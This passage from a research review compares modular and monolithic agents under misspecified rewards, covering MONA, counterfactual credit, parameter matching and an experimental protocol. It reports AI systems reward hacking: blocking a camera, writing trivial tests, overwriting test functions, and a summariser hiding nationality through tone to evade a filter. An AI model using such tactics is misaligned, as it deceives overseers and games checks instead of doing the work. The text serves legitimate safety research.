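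The Reader lost less accuracy because it could improve within its role, by getting better at extracting answers from passages. A very weak anchor even seemed to help, since the Reader scored 41% with it against 34% without any anchor in the same comparison. But the unanchored Reader reached 44.7% in the main results, so the evidence that mild enforcement improves accuracy is weak.

### Rewarding each step without its consequences

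Role Anchor keeps the common reward and adds a penalty. A designer can instead change how far the reward reaches. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this with a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of the full return, MONA scores an action by

r_immediate + r_approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. The overseer must make this judgement without observing what the action actually led to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

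If the cleaning robot tips out its bin in one step and collects the dust in the next, tipping earns nothing immediately, but ordinary training reinforces it because collecting the dust then earns a reward of 40. MONA does not pass that reward back to the tipping step, and an overseer has no reason to approve of emptying the bin onto an office floor. If tipping and collecting happen within one step, the robot receives the reward in that step, and MONA offers no protection unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the reward.

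Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no incentive to control later states and rewards. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking.

They tested MONA in three settings, giving ordinary training and MONA the same reward for each step:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but very simple tests, which made bad programs easy to pass. MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate high-quality tests.
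- **Loan decisions.** A language model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model described identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions came to depend on nationality. MONA's decisions did not, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.
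- **Blocking a camera.** An agent in a grid world earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this happen, so the agent could earn a second point by first blocking the camera with a box. Ordinary training produced this trick, but MONA did not.

These experiments measured the intended behaviour separately from the training reward, so they test resistance to a misspecified reward more directly than the role-drift experiments do. In each setting a single policy took all the steps, so the limit on its behaviour came from the training signal. A designer therefore doesn't need separate modules to impose such a limit.

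### When the limit leaks

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version of the loan task in which a frozen model read each summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The summariser could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions reflected this.

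A separate decision-maker did not help because the summariser's reward still depended on the decision-maker's output. The Decomposer is likewise rewarded for whatever makes the Solver succeed, so it would still be rewarded for planting answers even if the Solver were frozen.

When approval doesn't depend on outcomes, an agent can't learn a good strategy if its overseer fails to see why the early steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which played a brilliant move that top players at first took for a blunder. In early 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the dangers that would justify this loss of performance were still limited. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take one step, such as the coding agent writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

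The overseer's quality matters too. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in the camera task with predictions from simple trained classifiers. In the data released with MONA, a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA with exact approval did the intended task in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned approval never used the trick, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiments. Most configurations were run only once. An agent that can hardly do the task has little chance to exploit it, so this result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe after enough training.

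### Paying each module for the difference it makes

Counterfactual credit is another way to change a module's training signal. If R is the team's reward and R₋ᵢ is the reward when module i's contribution is removed or replaced, module i receives

Cᵢ = R − R₋ᵢ.

Under counterfactual credit assignment, a module that adds nothing gets no credit for the others' success. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this approach to discourage free-riding between two language models, with gains that vary across models and datasets. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) compares alternative contributions by running each one through to the final reward, which accounts for how later agents respond. Both methods aim to improve performance on the given reward.

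Counterfactual credit would not by itself stop role drift. In the earlier example, replacing a planted answer with an honest sub-question lowers the expected reward by 0.6, so the Decomposer would receive credit for planting answers, which its designer wanted to prevent.

It might still help against a weak grader. Andrew Park, in a Stanford course project called *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, trained teams of three language-model agents to write code together. Each agent had eight billion parameters and its own adapter. A three-billion-parameter model graded their work without seeing the real tests, which Park used only to measure success. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard errors for the difference between the grade and the true pass rate.

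| Reward given to each agent | True pass rate | Grader's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, same grade for everyone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, a separate grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Separate grades did no better than a shared one, probably because they came from the same unreliable grader. The grader gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, not far below the 0.73 it gave passing ones, and in its explanations it praised the team's discussion even when the code failed every test.

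It is less clear why counterfactual credit worked so well. As with a critic's prediction, subtracting a score that doesn't depend on an agent's own action normally leaves the average update unchanged. That rule doesn't apply exactly here, because Park multiplied the credit by a second measure of how well the team did, and later messages could depend on earlier ones. The project did not determine which of these differences reduced the gaming. It also used one pair of models and only 50 test problems, and counterfactual credit required extra calls to the grader.

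### Preventing collusion without losing cooperation

A designer could prevent modules from colluding through a shared reward by rewarding each one only for its own output. A Decomposer rewarded for abstract, well-formed sub-questions would gain nothing by planting answers in them, but it would also have no incentive to learn which questions its Solver can answer. Suppose the Solver correctly answers "In which country is Mount Everest?" 80% of the time and "Which state contains the world's highest summit?" only 40% of the time. The questions are equally abstract and well formed, so the separate reward scores them equally, while the shared reward favours the one the Solver answers correctly more often.

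The shared reward encourages both clear wording and planted answers because both help the Solver. Strict separation removes both incentives. It would also remove the incentive for an evaluator and a generator to exchange useful feedback, which they could otherwise have learned to do. In the planning system, the Actor's own reward discouraged it from relying on the Editor's repairs, but the Editor still worked toward the final result, so the separation was only partial.

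MONA allows some cooperation, such as clear wording, because an overseer can approve of it in advance. But its agents can learn to help one another only in ways the overseer recognises as helpful, so they cannot learn useful habits that nobody would have predicted.

Another option is to keep the shared reward but restrict what one module can pass to the next. A filter could reject any sub-question that names an entity found in the passages but not in the original question. The Decomposer could still learn which wording suits its Solver, but it could no longer write "Nepal". It might instead learn to identify the country by its capital, Kathmandu, with the city's name disguised to pass the filter, much as the loan model conveyed nationality through tone. The more freely a module can phrase its messages, the harder it is to write a filter that blocks every hint.

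## How to match size and training budget fairly

Several of the comparisons above changed more than the architecture. The three separate planning models that failed on Mystery BlocksWorld had three times as many parameters as the shared model, and the grid-world modules learned from a reward shaped differently from the monolithic agent's. A fair comparison would hold everything else equal, but matching one resource usually makes another unequal. Size needs particular care because it can affect both how well an agent does its task and whether it finds loopholes in its reward.

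### What equal parameters leave unequal

Dulberg and colleagues report the same total for their modular and monolithic agents, 1.09 million parameters. Each network received 40 numbers: the levels of four resources in a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, plus the agent's four bodily needs. It produced a value for each of four actions. With two hidden layers of width w, such a network has

(40w + w) + (w² + w) + (4w + 4) = w² + 46w + 4

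parameters, where the brackets count the weights and biases of the first hidden layer, the second hidden layer and the output. Dulberg and colleagues give the widths but not the number of layers. Two hidden layers fit their total, whereas one would give the monolithic agent about 46,000 parameters and three about 2.1 million.

| | Monolithic agent | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 1, of width 1,024 | 4, of width 500 |
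| Total parameters | 1,095,684 | 1,092,016 |
| Parameters in each network | 1,095,684 | 273,004 |
| Multiplications per decision | 1.09 million | 1.09 million |
| Environment steps | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Network updates, at one per network per step | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Reward numbers received | 30,000 | 120,000 |

If the modular agent and the monolithic network have the same total number of parameters, each module is a quarter of the monolithic network's size. If each module instead had as many parameters as the monolithic network, the modular agent would have 4.4 million in total.

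The number of parameters active in a decision can also differ from the total. Here the arbiter adds up the values from all four networks, so every parameter is active and the two designs use almost the same amount of computation. An arbiter that picks one module to act, like Simpkins and Isbell's, needs to run only itself and that module, so with the same total it would use little more than a quarter of the computation. In a pipeline of language models, computation also depends on how much text each module writes. Kim and Liu (2026) observe in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* that communication between agents can leave too little of the budget for the task itself.

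The last two rows of the table show a less obvious inequality. The modular agent makes four times as many updates, which takes no extra computation because each network is a quarter of the size. But it also receives four reward numbers at every step, while the monolithic agent receives one. A designer can equalise this by giving a single network the same four numbers through four value heads. This is better than giving the modular agent a quarter of the steps, which would leave it with much less experience of the environment.

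Updates and data are not interchangeable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that training a reward model on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once.

If the rewards come from human judgements, the modules may have to share a limited supply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the true reward a policy can gain grows roughly as

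√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured as a KL divergence. Suppose four modules divide 300,000 comparisons equally. If labels are the limiting factor, √log M falls from 3.55 to 3.35 for each module, a loss of only 6%. But Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance, so dividing 6,000 comparisons among four modules could ruin all of them. Aouad and colleagues also recommend that K grow in line with log M. A value of K that is safe for one well-trained reward model may therefore be too high for modules with fewer labels each. Their law describes a single reward model, so these figures for several modules are an extrapolation.

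Tuning is harder to count. *THEIA* (2026), a paper on a modular network for three-valued logic, reports that one Transformer baseline never exceeded about 43% accuracy, the level of guessing from class frequencies, at the learning rate chosen for it. A tuned Transformer of a slightly different design worked well. An untuned baseline can therefore make its rival look good. Dulberg and colleagues instead tuned the monolithic agent and copied its settings to the modular one. The copied discount factor helps separate Q-learners avoid some of their planning traps, so this choice may handicap the modular agent less than it seems to.

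A designer could match agents by ability instead of by resources, comparing them once they do the task equally well. This requires a measure of ability other than the proxy. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests for individual features of a program and kept back tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents did about equally well on the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones differed widely. Ability also affects how often agents cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models exploited planted loopholes more often as the tasks became harder, so a less able design may exploit loopholes more often simply because the task is harder for it.

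### Weak modules can look safe

Suppose only networks with more than 500,000 parameters can learn a certain exploit. The monolithic agent in the table would learn it and none of the modules would. The modular controller would seem to resist the faulty reward, but a monolithic policy with 273,000 parameters would have resisted it just as well.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and blood glucose control, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. As networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a particular size.

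In one traffic simulation, the designer wanted short commutes but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck. If the network size at which this behavior appears lay between the size of one module and the size of the monolithic network, researchers comparing the two would attribute to modularity a difference caused by size.

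Pan and colleagues always made the actor and the critic the same size, so their results don't show whether the exploit required a larger policy or a better value estimate. That distinction matters for designs that divide only the critic.

Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered much less. They trained language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model, and used a larger "gold" reward model as the true objective. The larger policy gained less from training, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues. Gao's two models differed in size only by a factor of five and could already write fluent answers, whereas Pan's networks learned their tasks from scratch, and one of those that behaved acceptably had only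 four hidden units.

The size of the proxy reward model mattered more in Gao's experiments, where larger ones were harder to overoptimise. But size does not guarantee robustness. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploited common weaknesses. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 and 8 billion.

In some results from 2026, larger models exploited misspecified rewards less. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures and to refuse unsafe requests. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model judged whether each answer was reward hacking.

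| Parameters | Answers judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% |

Increasing model size reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of cases. Among Zhao's coding agents, the less capable models also had larger gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. That gap may partly reflect inability, because a weak agent can honestly try to combine several features and fail.

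Greater ability makes both honest work and exploits easier, so its effect probably depends on which of the two it helps more. Refusing takes little skill, which may be why the smallest models in Yao's experiment relied on refusals most. Small models may also favour crude shortcuts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

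A difference in capacity could therefore make modules look either safer or less safe than they are. If a modular network hacks its reward less than a larger single policy does, the gap can't be treated as a lower bound on what modularity contributed, because the extra parameters might be the reason the larger network fails. Treating the gap as a lower bound is common, and it is reasonable for accuracy, which extra parameters should improve. *THEIA* does this for its modular network, which had 1.5 million parameters when its main rivals had about 1.8 times as many.

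Comparing methods at a single matched size isn't enough, because their ranking can change with scale. Yao and colleagues compared three training algorithms under an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted a point for anything else. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the DAPO algorithm led to hacking in 67.2% of answers, far more than GRPO. With 8 billion parameters, the figure for DAPO was 45.5%, the lowest of the three. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also found that results changed with scale. A group of training methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs on models with 70 billion.

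### Modules that do not specialise

Equal parameter counts mean little if some modules do hardly any work. Mittal and colleagues studied this by training about 20,000 networks, with roughly equal parameter counts within each comparison. In one task, a network received two numbers and a label c, and had to compute

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

Each label stood for a rule with its own pair of coefficients, and the number of rules ranged from 2 to 32. The researchers compared four designs:

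- a monolithic network that received the numbers and the label
- a modular network in which each module also produced a confidence score, which set its share of the output
- a modular network in which only the label determined each module's share
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The assigned modules' lead over the second design shows how much performance a network loses when it doesn't learn to divide the work well among its modules. As the number of rules grew, the networks underused more of their modules. Choosing modules by the label alone helped, but not enough to match the assigned modules. With few rules, a monolithic network often did as well as the ordinary modular one, and sometimes better.

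If one of four equal modules is never active, a quarter of the matched parameters go unused. A comparison could then show no benefit from modularity because the agent was not modular in practice. Researchers who test a controller that learns how to divide work among its modules should therefore include a version with assigned roles, and record how much each module contributes.

Mittal and colleagues trained on correct targets with unlimited fresh data, so their results don't bear directly on proxy rewards. They also did not tune the settings for each design, and doing so might have changed the small margin between modular and monolithic networks.

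### A protocol for testing resistance to a faulty reward

A fairer experiment could be modeled on the cleaning robot, with its faulty dust reward as the deliberate fault and a hidden measure of dust removed and damage done. The environment should allow both of the robot's exploits, tipping out the plant pots, which lowers another reward, and emptying the bin, which does not. If it allowed only one, the result could depend on which one the researchers chose.

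The main comparison crosses the architecture with the separation of rewards:

| | Every output learns the combined reward | Each output learns one component |
|---|---|---|
| **One network** | Monolithic policy | Value heads on a shared trunk |
| **Four networks with the same total size** | Ensemble | Separate value modules |

Most experiments compare only the top left with the bottom right, which changes both the network structure and the reward separation. Suppose 80% of monolithic runs learn to empty the bin, but only 50% of runs with either kind of four-network agent do. Splitting the network would then have helped, and separating the rewards would have added nothing.

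Each of these four designs should run once with a sum and once with a gate as the combining rule, making eight arms. The rule merges the rewards before training for agents that learn the combined reward, and merges the value estimates when the agent acts for the others. With a sum, exact values give the same total either way, so a gap between the two designs in the top row would come from errors in learning. With a gate, the gap could also come from when the merging happens.

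Every arm of the experiment must receive the same component rewards, with the same scales and upper limits. All value estimates should describe the policy the agent actually follows, as in Sarsa. Local Q-learning can be added as another arm, but its agents may look safe only because they get stuck.

Several further controls rule out other explanations:

| Control | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
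| A monolithic policy with 273,000 parameters | The modular agent avoids the exploit only because its parts are small |
| One network of that size, trained on the faulty reward alone | No module could have learned the exploit |
| Four modules of 1.1 million parameters against one network of 4.4 million | The result holds at only one size |
| Every design trained on the true objective | The agent avoids the exploit because it can't do the task |
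| Runs that start from a policy that already uses the exploit | The agent simply never discovered it |

The first control is not enough by itself, because a small monolithic policy must learn all four objectives with the capacity a module uses for one. The second control shows how a network of that size performs when it learns only the faulty objective. The last control tests whether training removes an exploit once the agent has found it.

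Researchers can tune every design fairly by giving each the same number of trials on a version of the task with a correctly specified reward, then keeping those settings when they test with the misspecified one. If they instead choose settings by proxy return, they will favour those that exploit the proxy best. Choosing by true return uses information that a real designer would not have.

The results should plot true return against proxy return throughout training. For dust alone, a robot that cleans as intended earns 10 an hour on both measures. A clumsy robot that cleans at half speed earns 5 on both, while a robot that spends half its time spilling earns 25 on the proxy and 5 on the true objective. The last two have the same true return, so the proxy return is needed to tell the clumsy robot from the one exploiting the reward.

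Gao and colleagues provide another reason to use proxy return as the horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning moved their policies much further in KL divergence than choosing the best of many answers did, but the two methods looked far more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to match the amount of optimisation across agents that learn differently.

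Training should continue until the proxy return levels off. Otherwise, a controller that learns slowly may look more resistant only because it is at an earlier point on the same curve. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, a drop that would not have appeared if training had stopped at step 100.

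Finally, the experiment needs many runs with different random seeds, because whether a run discovers an exploit depends partly on luck. If four of five monolithic runs and one of five modular runs learn the exploit, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.21, which is weak evidence of any difference. If the true exploit rates are 60% and 40%, researchers need about 97 runs of each type of controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 90% and 50%, they need about 20 of each.

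### Existing testbeds

Pan's simulators are a good base for comparing value modules. Their true objectives already have several parts, such as the health, economic and political costs of an epidemic policy. The networks are small enough for many runs, and the original experiments show which proxies lead to exploitation and at roughly what network size. Researchers would still have to divide each proxy into component rewards and give the same components to every arm.

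Coding tasks suit role pipelines better, because one module can plan or write tests while another writes the program. Beigi and colleagues used 3,200 training problems and a test program with three known loopholes. When they closed two partway through training, the model shifted to the third. A modular design should be tested the same way, because it might block one exploit but redirect training towards another.

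A testbed is useful only if the monolithic agent learns to exploit it in more than a few runs, because otherwise a modular agent has no room to do better. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with an exploitable checker, and a secure checker for comparison. Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit it very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. A 4-billion-parameter model seemed too weak to study.

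Another open coding environment avoids this problem. It lets a model overwrite the function that tests its program, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to do so within about 100 training steps in every run. The rate of hacking or attempted hacking was 0.09% before training, and successful hacking reached 79% after it. A run took about three hours on four processors, so 20 runs in each of eight arms would take about 480 hours on the same hardware, not counting controls. The environment mainly rewards correct answers, with a small bonus for format, so comparing value heads would require adding more component rewards.

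*SpecBench* and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* test finished models instead of training them on a faulty reward. They could show whether a modular controller trained elsewhere also behaves better on unfamiliar tasks, but not whether its structure helped it resist the faulty reward during training.

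## What controlled comparisons have found

Researchers have compared divided and undivided agents in grid worlds, on a simulated robot and in teams of language models. Most of these comparisons measured performance on tasks with sound rewards or goals, so they are only indirect evidence of which kind of agent better resists a misspecified reward. The comparisons also differ in how much they held equal, and in some the two agents had different rewards.

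### Four needs in a grid world

In the grid world of Dulberg and colleagues, the resources for the four bodily needs lie in different places. Every need starts at a level of 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls by 0.004 at each step, so an agent that stays with one resource runs short of the others. The modular and monolithic agents had matching total parameters, inputs and training steps. The researchers scored both by adding up the four needs' distances from their targets at each step and averaging the totals over the second half of training.

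The clearest result is that the modular agent needed little random exploration. Every agent began by choosing its moves at random, and the researchers cut the share of random moves to 1% over a period that they varied from one step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with longer periods. The modular agent's performance hardly depended on the period. With a single step, which meant only about 300 random moves in a run of 30,000 steps, it did at least as well as the best monolithic agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each module also learns from moves that the others prompt. For example, when the food module's values dominate, the agent visits places that the water module's values would have led it to avoid, and the water module learns from those visits too.

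This could help or hurt when the reward is faulty. The dust robot first spilled its bin through a random action, so fewer random actions would mean fewer accidental spills. But a battery module that drives the robot somewhere unfamiliar could expose the dust module to an exploit it would not have encountered alone.

The experiment can't settle the question because its reward contains no such exploit. Each agent earns the amount by which its unmet need falls and loses the same amount when that need rises. Letting a need grow in order to satisfy it again, like spilling dust to collect it, therefore earns nothing overall, and produces a net loss when later rewards are discounted.

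### Did the clamp test the architecture or the reward?

Halfway through training, the researchers fixed the fourth need at 20, a level that had not occurred earlier in training. On average over 50 runs, the modular agents kept the other three needs steady, while the monolithic agents lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The agents' different reward formulas may explain part of this. If dᵢ is the distance of need i from its target, the monolithic agent earns the fall in

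D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while the module for need i earns the fall in dᵢ². A need fixed at 20 has a distance of 15, and 15⁴ is 50,625. The table shows what each agent earns for reducing one of the other distances from 1 to 0.9.

| | Monolithic agent | Module for that need |
|---|---|---|
| All four distances start at 1 | √4 − √3.6561 = 0.088 | 0.19 |
| Fourth need fixed at a distance of 15 | √50,628 − √50,627.6561 = 0.0008 | 0.19 |
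| Fourth need removed from the formula | √3 − √2.6561 = 0.102 | 0.19 |

For small changes, the monolithic agent earns the module's reward multiplied by dᵢ²/D. The clamp reduces this factor from 1/2 to about 1/225.

Dulberg and colleagues write that the clamped need no longer changed and so contributed no reward. It contributed none directly, but their formula adds up all four needs, including the clamped one, so its 50,625 stays under the square root and shrinks the reward for the other three. Unless their program dropped the clamped need, the monolithic agent's reward for the other three fell to less than a hundredth of its former size, while the modules' rewards did not change.

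Dividing every reward by the same number would not change the best policy, and the clamp nearly does this relative to the fourth powers of the other distances. But it could still make learning harder, because a network that had learned differences of tenths now had to learn differences of thousandths. The network's memory also held 30,000 experiences, as many as the whole run produced, so it kept training on old experiences with much larger rewards.

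The smaller reward can't explain any disturbance in the first few steps after the clamp, because the network hadn't yet learned from it. The modules also received the unfamiliar value of 20 as an input, and they still performed well. The modular design may be more robust, or the modules may have relearned quickly because their rewards were intact. Two tests would help to separate these explanations: stopping all learning at the clamp, and training the monolithic agent on the sum of the four squared distances. With that sum, the clamped need would add 225 both before and after each step, so it would cancel out, and the agent would receive 0.19, as the module does.

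If we treat the clamped need as a stuck sensor, the test does show how one bad reading can weaken the incentive to pursue every other objective. But the square root causes this, and a monolithic agent that used a plain sum would avoid it.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used a wider range of environments. Modular agents again explored without an imposed schedule and coped better with changes in the environment. They also scaled well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the better adaptation and scaling to exploration and a more efficient representation of the task.

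The monolithic agents in the follow-up pursued "a single aggregate measure of success". If that measure is the same square root, the difference in reward remains and grows with the number of needs. When N needs are equally far from their targets, a monolithic agent earns 1/√N of what a module earns for the same small improvement, or half with four needs and a quarter with 16. In that case, the reward formula could explain part of the monolithic agents' poor scaling.

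Both studies measure whether agents keep their needs near target. An agent that does so perfectly has nothing more to gain under either reward, so neither study contains a misspecified proxy in the intended sense.

Dividing an agent can also speed up learning when there is only one reward. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, the modular agent's critic estimated a belief from its observations and previous action, then used that belief to estimate value. An agent without this division needed much longer training to weigh its sources of information correctly. The study divided the agent's computation but not its objective, so it gives no evidence on whether separate objectives limit the effects of a misspecified reward.

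### Thirty-six language-model workflows

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made a broader comparison. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and on programming. The models worked in three arrangements:

- **Evaluator and generator.** A generator answers, and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with comments.
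- **Voting.** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator produces the final answer.
- **Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

In half the runs, all the roles shared one adapter. In the other half, each type of role had its own, so the three voters still shared one. The researchers trained each of the 36 configurations once. Every role received the same reward, which depended on whether the final answer was correct.

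The baseline was a single model trained alone on the same problems. Its 1.7-billion-parameter version answered 49.9% of the mathematics problems correctly. The next table gives the results for workflows that use models of the same size, with a separate adapter for each role.

| Workflow | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and generator | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Voting | 31.2% | 50.9% |
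| Orchestrator and workers | 32.1% | 55.5% |

All three workflows appear to beat the single model, but each calls its model several times per problem, and the orchestrator workflow makes five calls. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested the model they had trained alone in every role of each workflow, without further training for those roles. It matched or beat the trained voting and orchestrator workflows. Only the evaluator and generator with separate adapters did better, on mathematics at all three sizes and on programming at the two smaller ones.

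The evaluator in the successful workflow learned mostly to send back answers that had been cut off, not to check whether answers were correct. On mathematics, the generator could write at most 5,120 tokens per turn, and many first attempts reached that limit before they were finished. At 1.7 billion parameters, the evaluator sent back 683 of the 756 wrong first attempts that had been cut off, but only 2 of the 99 wrong first attempts that were complete. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer did about as well as the trained evaluator, and letting the single model write an answer two or three times as long closed most of the gap between it and the workflow.

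The evaluator module almost never rejected a finished answer that was wrong, even though it had its own adapter and an accurate final reward. An answer that exploited a faulty checker would usually be finished too, so an evaluator might not catch it.

### Hidden differences between shared and separate policies

Separate adapters usually learned faster than a shared one and reached a higher peak. In the voting workflow with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, separate adapters peaked at 50.9% on mathematics and the shared one at 46.5%. But much of this difference came from how the training software averaged the loss.

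The software averaged each output's loss over its tokens. If an aggregator writes 200 tokens and a voter writes 4,000, each of the aggregator's tokens counts 20 times as much as each of the voter's. With separate adapters, this imbalance between roles does not matter, because each role updates its own weights. With a shared adapter, the role that wrote short final decisions dominated the updates on mathematics, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles by output length in the voting workflow, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak.

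The number of updates also differed, because the training software made one for every 512 outputs. With separate adapters, the adapter used by the three voters received three updates at each training step, and the aggregator's received one. A shared adapter received all four. In the two larger models, the voters' and workers' adapters drifted after their peak on mathematics, and accuracy declined. In a test at 1.7 billion parameters, merging the voters' three updates into one delayed the decline.

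Test accuracy and the share of training episodes with a correct answer fell at the same time, which suggests that this decline was not proxy-reward capture. Under capture, test accuracy could also have fallen, but the training reward would have held steady or kept rising.

The reward for individual roles had a mild fault, because a voter who answered wrongly still earned full reward if the final answer was right. Scoring each voter on its own answer removed this fault, but the voters still ended up less accurate than the model trained alone. The shared reward widened this accuracy gap late in training but did not cause it.

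The comparison held the base models, training problems and nominal number of training steps equal, but not the generated text, model calls, trainable parameters, updates per adapter or total computation. The researchers ran each configuration with only one random seed, and they chose each run's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they reported its accuracy. They treat differences of less than about two percentage points as ties. Because the final reward checked answers accurately, the study is strong evidence against assuming that separate roles improve ability, but it did not test a faulty checker.

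### One critic or two on a humanoid robot

In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and reach for targets, using two designs. Both had one actor for the legs and another for the right arm, so neither was fully monolithic. In the first design, a single critic handled the walking and reaching rewards combined, and the combined signal trained both actors. In the second, there were two critics, and each actor learned only from its own reward. A fault in the reaching reward therefore could not directly train the legs to behave badly in the second design, which is the kind of containment that supporters of modular controllers want.

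In the first evaluation, the policy with two critics performed much better than the policy with one, but the robot's fingers were held open. The one-critic policy had controlled the fingers for 18,838 of its 20,000 training iterations. Yardımcı then tested the same policy again, this time letting it control the fingers.

| Standing robot | One critic, fingers held open | One critic, fingers controlled | Two critics |
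|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach a target | 22.6 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Valid reaches per 1,000 steps | 7.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Targets validly reached | 53.8% | 59.4% | 65.2% |

This correction cut the speed advantage from a factor of 3.5 to 1.3. When the robot was walking, the policies made almost the same number of valid reaches per 1,000 steps (13.3 and 13.7).

The one-critic and two-critic runs used the same robot, observations, network widths and number of iterations, but they followed different sequences of training tasks and had different reward weights. The arm actor also had 12 outputs in one run and 5 in the other. The evaluation replaced the one-critic policy's leg controller with that of the two-critic run. Each design had a single run with no fixed seed. Yardımcı concludes that the study can't isolate the effect of the critic, and points to cleaner comparisons within two other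 robotics papers, BeamDojo and CWI. In CWI's comparison, which tested control rather than the effect of a faulty reward, replacing three critics with one made the simulated robot's hand track its target less accurately.

The humanoid study touches on reward hacking. Yardımcı noticed that rewarding the policy for being near the target, while automatically replacing targets, could let it get credit for reaches it hadn't really made. A third version therefore added five countermeasures to the two-critic design, including a stricter definition of a valid reach that required the hand to travel a minimum distance within a time limit. This version reached 60.9% of targets validly while standing, compared with 65.2% without the countermeasures.

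The evaluation also counted reaches by position alone. With the fingers held open, the position-only rate exceeded the valid rate by 5.2 percentage points for one critic, 7.5 for two critics, and 11.0 for two critics with countermeasures. This excess may reflect nearby targets rather than gaming, so it isn't clear evidence that gaming was more common with two critics. Targets could be as close as 12 cm, and the hand only had to come within 6 cm. A hand could therefore reach a target by moving 6 cm and still fail the validity test, which required 10 cm of movement. The study also did not test whether the number of critics changes how well the countermeasures work, because the one-critic design never received them.

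### Teams that stay within their roles

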